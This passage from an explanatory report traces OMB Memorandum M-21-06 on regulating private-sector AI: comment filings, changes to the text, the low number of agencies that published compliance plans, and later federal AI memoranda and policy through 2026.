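The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2020) asked OMB to extend the guidance to the government's own use of AI. It also asked for bans on secret profiling and on "unitary scoring", the practice of giving each person a single general-purpose score, and for a transparency requirement to keep automated decisions about people fair and accountable. OMB continued to exclude government use and added neither ban. It did add that agencies may need to require disclosures so that people can make informed decisions, which is much weaker than a general transparency requirement.

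Amnesty International's *Comment on Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2020) contained a longer list of requests. Amnesty wanted an explicit right to a remedy for people affected by AI, human rights impact assessments, regular audits, and a way to challenge automated decisions. It also wanted agencies to contact affected communities directly instead of waiting for them to comment. None of these requests has a clear counterpart in the final text.

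To show why safeguards were necessary, Amnesty described a simulation of a predictive policing program using crime data from Oakland, California. Police had recorded more crime in areas with more Black residents, so the program sent more officers there. Those officers made more arrests, which were added to the data and reinforced the next predictions. The kind of comparison OMB recommended, in this case between the program and existing policing, could miss this problem if it relied on the same arrest records.

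OMB's published changes match the business filings better than the rights groups' filings, partly because of what each side asked for. The Chamber mostly proposed edits to a document it liked. EPIC and Amnesty wanted new prohibitions and rights, which a memorandum of non-binding advice could not have created for the private sector. Some of Amnesty's requests, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, had little to do with the memorandum's subject. But OMB could easily have recommended human rights impact assessments or outreach to affected communities, and it did neither.

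There is still too little evidence to conclude that business had captured the process. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that agreement between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. OMB already favoured light regulation in January, before any of these groups had commented, so it would probably have preferred the Chamber's suggestions anyway. In the wider research the paper reviews, some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while large computational studies find at best weak associations between what commenters request and what the rules contain.

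### Other changes to the text

The draft excluded "strong" or "general" AI from its scope, meaning AI that might be conscious, could match or outperform people across many domains, or could improve its own general cognitive abilities to a human level or beyond. OMB deleted the exclusion but kept the statement that the guidance focuses on narrow AI. The American Bankers Association had supported that focus, while noting that general AI raised important questions for later.

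The deletion matters more now that companies sell general-purpose models. The draft could have excluded such a model from the guidance once it performed at a human level in enough fields, but the final text does not expressly exclude it.

OMB also removed the word "autonomy". The draft had listed it among the things AI could put at risk, and the final text replaced it with "personal choice". A sentence about AI increasing "human autonomy" became one about AI improving or assisting human decision-making. Personal choice is arguably narrower, since someone can have many choices and still be manipulated. OMB partly offset this change by adding the passage in principle 1 on people's ability to make informed decisions. It also added public health, safety and security to the list of things at risk.

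The changes on data quality are harder to defend. In the draft, OMB had reminded agencies under principle 3 that training data must be good enough for its intended use. The Chamber asked OMB to define this requirement flexibly. Business Roundtable wanted more on the subject and named erroneous or biased data as one cause of discriminatory outcomes. OMB deleted the sentence. It also cut a passage under principle 5 about how data quality and changes in how people work with AI could alter the technology's risks and benefits.

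Business Roundtable got a reference to the Information Quality Act, a law on the quality of information that federal agencies publish. It had quoted a 2019 OMB memorandum about the Act, and a footnote in the final text cites the same memorandum. However, the Roundtable wanted OMB to discuss how agencies could help developers judge whether government datasets were fit for building AI. The footnote instead concerns agencies' own use of AI.

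OMB also made a smaller edit to how agencies should talk about AI. The draft told them to communicate in a way that gives the public "appropriate trust" in the technology. The final text changed this to a way that "promotes public trust". Appropriate trust could mean less trust in an unreliable product, whereas promoting trust suggests that more is always better. Google had urged agencies to help demystify AI and highlight its benefits to society, but its wording was too different to suggest that OMB borrowed it.

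OMB strengthened the arguments both for and against regulation. It expanded its warning against precaution, saying that excessive caution could undermine American leadership in AI. It also added several of the passages most favourable to regulation, including those on narrowly tailored rules, accidents and privacy. The draft had said that holding back from new regulation "may be appropriate", and OMB qualified this with "in some cases".

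## Whether agencies complied and what became of the guidance

In late 2022, eighteen months after the deadline for agency plans, Lawrence and two colleagues at Stanford University looked for plans from 41 agencies that probably had to publish one. They found five. The other 36 agencies, or 88 percent, had posted nothing that met the requirement. The researchers published the result in a white paper in December 2022 and presented it at a conference in August 2023.

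### How the researchers counted

The search for plans was part of a larger study of whether the US government could carry out its own AI policies. Lawrence and colleagues went line by line through Executive Order 13859, the AI in Government Act of 2020, and a December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI. From public material, they could verify that officials had carried out roughly 27 percent of 45 requirements. For Executive Order 13859, they could verify 9 of 23, including OMB's duty to write M-21-06, and found too little public information to judge another 13. The agency plans were the only requirement in that order that they marked as unmet.

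To count missing plans, they first had to work out who owed one. The officials responsible for naming the "implementing agencies" had not published a list. The researchers asked a member of the committee and got no answer, so they drew up their own:

- the 15 executive departments
- the 19 independent regulatory agencies named in federal law
- six other bodies of Cabinet rank, including OMB and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)
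- the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the foreign aid agency, because it had a place at the National Security Council

They then looked for each plan on the agency's guidance page, through a web search, through the agency's own search engine and in the library of AI.gov, the government's AI website. They kept the searches simple because the plans were supposed to inform the public, and an ordinary reader should have been able to find them.

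Some of the list's choices are debatable. It includes OMB and two commissions that hear disputes over workplace and mine safety, none of which is an obvious regulator of AI. It omits the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, although the researchers cited that commission's work on job discrimination as an example of regulation that could cover AI. A better list would probably have produced a similar result, since only three of the 15 departments and none of the 19 independent agencies had published a plan. The departments without one included Transportation, which oversees aviation and vehicle safety, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development.

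Three agencies without a plan had published related documents. The State Department had published a data strategy, and the science directorate of Homeland Security and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had each published an AI strategy. The researchers did not count these because they contained much less about regulation than M-21-06 required.

### What the five agencies wrote

The table shows how many entries each agency made under the template's five headings.

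| Agency | Statutes | Information collections | Priority uses | Barriers | Planned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Health and Human Services | 11 or 12 | 32 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Veterans Affairs | 0 | 0 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| EPA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| USAID | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Department of Energy entered "none" in every section. Its *M-21-06* (2021), a web page dated 15 August 2021, contains only one sentence, which states that the department "has no information in response" to the memorandum. The department was using AI, and one of its offices had boasted of more than 60 AI projects in 2020, but M-21-06 covered only AI outside government, so those projects did not belong in the plan. The department does regulate some private activity, such as the energy efficiency of appliances. It gave no reasons for its response, so it is unclear whether anyone checked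 if AI mattered there.

The plan that USAID (2022) posted also has a negative answer under every heading, but the agency had an obvious reason, since it had no authority to regulate AI. It may not have been required to produce a plan.

EPA (2021) wrote much more but reported almost as little. It found no explicit authority over AI, no private-sector applications within its remit and no barriers, and it planned no rules. Most of the text is about research and possible uses by environmental agencies, such as simulating human behaviour that affects exposure to chemicals, or choosing which sites to inspect. Much of this is government use, which M-21-06 excluded. EPA listed all ten of the memorandum's principles and promised to be guided by them, but did not explain what it would do differently.

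The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 14 priority uses, such as identifying patients at risk of suicide and sorting incoming medical images. The template asked for uses within the agency's regulatory authority, yet the department listed no authority to regulate AI. It may have thought the question was about AI it wanted to use itself. The three barriers it named were all privacy laws, including the health privacy law HIPAA, so the department could do little about them without Congress.

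The plan from Health and Human Services (HHS) was far more detailed. Lawrence and colleagues counted 11 statutes in it. Two of these do not mention AI directly but might give the department indirect authority over AI that involves health data or technology. Alex Engler counted 12 statutes in Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*. The department also listed 32 collections of information. Of its 12 priority uses, seven were private applications under its authority, such as an algorithm for treating wrist fractures. Four were ways to influence private development, for example by improving datasets, and one was an internal tool that companies could adopt. The ten barriers it listed included data silos, intellectual property and worries about sharing data under HIPAA.

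HHS was also the only one of the five agencies to list planned regulatory actions. One of the four actions it listed was to impose clinical holds, which stop or delay a trial, on medical devices. Agencies could therefore use the template to report restrictions as well as plans to remove barriers.

Part of the contrast comes from the wording of the form, which asked for statutes that authorise rules "specifically" on AI. A strict reading excludes most of the older laws under which agencies already regulate products that now contain AI, so an agency could honestly answer "none" and still have considerable power over AI applications. EPA answered that it had no "explicit" authority, while HHS included statutes with only an indirect connection.

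Engler called even five plans out of 41 "a generous interpretation", because HHS was the only major agency with a thorough plan. He considered it a good example of how the exercise could help agencies prepare and inform the public, and he recommended that the other agencies complete theirs. HHS had already published an AI strategy in January 2021, and the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had an action plan for medical devices that use AI. Lawrence and colleagues thought this earlier work probably explained the depth of the plan's answers.

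### Why so few agencies published a plan

Some agencies may not have known that the requirement applied to them. Executive Order 13859 described implementing agencies as those that conduct basic AI research, deploy AI, provide educational grants, "and" regulate or give guidance on AI, which left it unclear whether an agency had to do all of these or only one. Neither the order nor M-21-06 defined "regulatory authorities." This ambiguity could excuse a small commission's failure to comply, but it would hardly excuse the Department of Transportation's.

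Lawrence and colleagues put more weight on a lack of capacity, by which they meant expertise and committed leadership as well as staff numbers. They cited an estimate that less than 2 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into government in 2020, compared with 60 percent who went into industry. A lack of capacity explains thin plans well, but it is a weaker explanation for missing plans, because any agency could have met the formal requirement by writing "none", as Energy did. But an agency that took the questions seriously would have needed people who understood both its statutes and the technology, and might have delayed its plan until it had them.

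Agencies also faced few consequences for not publishing, because outsiders could not sue to enforce the order. Earlier research had found that agencies publish required documents inconsistently on other subjects too. The researchers acknowledged that compliance might be no worse in AI policy than in other fields, since few comparable studies exist.

Lawrence and colleagues mentioned the change of president as a possible alternative to their own explanation. Joe Biden took office four months before the plans were due, and officials may have seen little point in carrying out a policy that they expected the new administration to drop. Consistent with this, Brookings reports that Biden's officials did not implement Executive Order 13859 further and started again with the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding October 2022 document with five principles for preventing harm to people's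 civil and economic rights.

The December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI offers a rough comparison. Trump signed it after losing the election, so agencies had at least as much reason to expect it to lapse as they did with M-21-06. It required them to publish inventories of how they used AI. In this case, the council of federal chief information officers followed up under Biden. In autumn 2021 it sent agencies instructions and a spreadsheet to fill in, with a deadline of March 2022. By that November, 16 of 37 large agencies (43 percent) had published an inventory. The order exempted independent regulatory agencies. If they are also excluded, the count of AI plans is 5 of 22 (23 percent).

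The comparison suggests that a departing president's order can fare better if the next administration follows it up, although the two groups of agencies are not identical and listing an agency's software is a different task from reviewing its legal powers. Compliance was poor even with follow-up, so the transition cannot be the whole explanation.

Outside attention may also have helped. After the white paper came out, eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation, including Transportation, Treasury, and Housing and Urban Development. All but one of the agencies known to have published an inventory at that stage were in a group whose financial management OMB has extra authority over. Lawrence and colleagues saw this as a sign that White House pressure matters, though there are too few agencies to establish it.

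### What a missing plan does and does not imply

The study relied on public material, so it would have missed any plan that an agency sent to OIRA but did not post. Failing to post a plan would still have broken the requirement to publish, but more agencies may have prepared plans than the study's count of five. The figures also date from November 2022 and exclude any plans that agencies posted later.

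Whether an agency published a plan is a poor guide to what it did about AI. The Department of Transportation had no plan by the researchers' count, but in the last days of Trump's first term it issued a separate document on automated vehicles that, according to Brookings, sought to remove regulatory requirements for them. This aim was closely in line with M-21-06. Other agencies without a plan moved towards more oversight. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required lenders to explain credit denials that came from AI systems, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission drafted a report on how to test products that use machine learning.

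HHS's long plan does not show that M-21-06 changed any rule, because the Food and Drug Administration had been working on AI in medical devices since at least 2019. Evidence of an effect would be a decision that an agency made differently because of the memorandum, and the plans do not contain one.

### The later memoranda on government AI

OMB got much better compliance with Memorandum M-24-10, which it issued on 28 March 2024. This memorandum was not a new version of M-21-06, since it governed federal agencies' own use of AI and not how they regulate companies. It required agencies to publish either compliance plans or a written determination that they did not use the kind of AI it covered.

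In January 2025, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* reported that 55 agencies had published one or the other. Of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, 19 (79 percent) published plans by the deadline, and the other five did so within several weeks. By comparison, 12 of the 15 executive departments had no plan under M-21-06 after a year and a half.

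Several things had changed by the time agencies' plans under M-24-10 came due. The president who was in office when OMB issued the memo was still in office. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, so someone was clearly responsible. Congress had also asked for public plans of this kind in the AI in Government Act, so the requirement had a basis in statute. These causes are hard to separate, but a convenient place to post the plans was not one of them, because M-24-10, unlike M-21-06, did not specify a web address. FedScoop reported in September 2024 that agencies had put their plans on different parts of their websites. Its first search found 22 plans, and several of the agencies whose plans it could not find replied that they would post them soon.

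As in 2021, agencies published plans of uneven quality. Stanford HAI found that the plans varied widely in detail and focus, and FedScoop quoted the researchers as saying that a lack of transparency and resources still hindered AI governance.

M-24-10 lasted about a year. In April 2025, with Trump back in office and Vought back at OMB, OMB issued a new memorandum, M-25-21. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, states that the new memorandum "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10. M-25-21 also concerns the government's own use of AI, and OMB specified that it does not supersede more general federal policies, so it did not replace M-21-06.

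The later documents are easy to confuse with the 2021 plans because their names are similar. HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB M-25-21* (2025), for instance, covers risk management for the department's own AI and how HHS would shut down systems that fail to comply. It does not update the list of statutes and barriers that HHS sent OMB under M-21-06.

### Traces of the memorandum since 2021

Two agencies still referred to the memorandum on their websites in 2026. In June, EPA's *Summary of Executive Order 13859* described the 2020 guidance and directed readers to the agency's response. In August, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page listed the department's plans under M-21-06 among its guidance documents. Government web pages often outlast the policies they describe, so these pages are weak evidence about whether agencies still treated the memorandum as guidance.

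The clearest sign that the memorandum was used beyond the agency plans is the *Trustworthy AI Playbook*, which HHS released nearly a year after its AI strategy. The playbook gives advice on building and deploying AI and assessing its risks. According to GovCIO Media's *HHS Releases Trustworthy AI Playbook, Website*, it was an attempt to meet the requirements of both M-21-06 and the December 2020 order on government AI. However, its main purpose was to help the department's leaders set policy and judge AI investments, rather than to decide how to regulate companies.

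Since 2025 the second Trump administration has pursued several of the same aims as M-21-06. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order on a national AI framework. According to Holland & Knight's tracker, *Federal AI Legislation and Regulation*, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed agencies to remove regulatory obstacles and restricted funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. Another law firm, Epstein Becker & Green, describes the goal as a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation, which, according to the National Law Review, called for federal AI law to displace state activity.

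M-21-06 had also warned about burdensome state laws, but it let each agency decide how to respond. The 2025 order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions, and the 2026 framework relies on Congress. These tools are stronger, and they reflect a general preference for one national standard rather than case-by-case judgement.

There is a similar overlap in health care. HHS asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care, and had received nearly 500 submissions by February 2026. It particularly wanted to hear from organisations that faced barriers to adopting AI, much as Vought's template had asked agencies to consult on barriers in 2021. But the National Law Review connects the request to the White House's newer AI Action Plan and to recent executive orders.

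These similarities are not evidence that officials were working from the 2020 memorandum. The president and budget director were the same as in 2020, and both had favoured light regulation of AI then, so they could easily have arrived at similar policies without consulting it.
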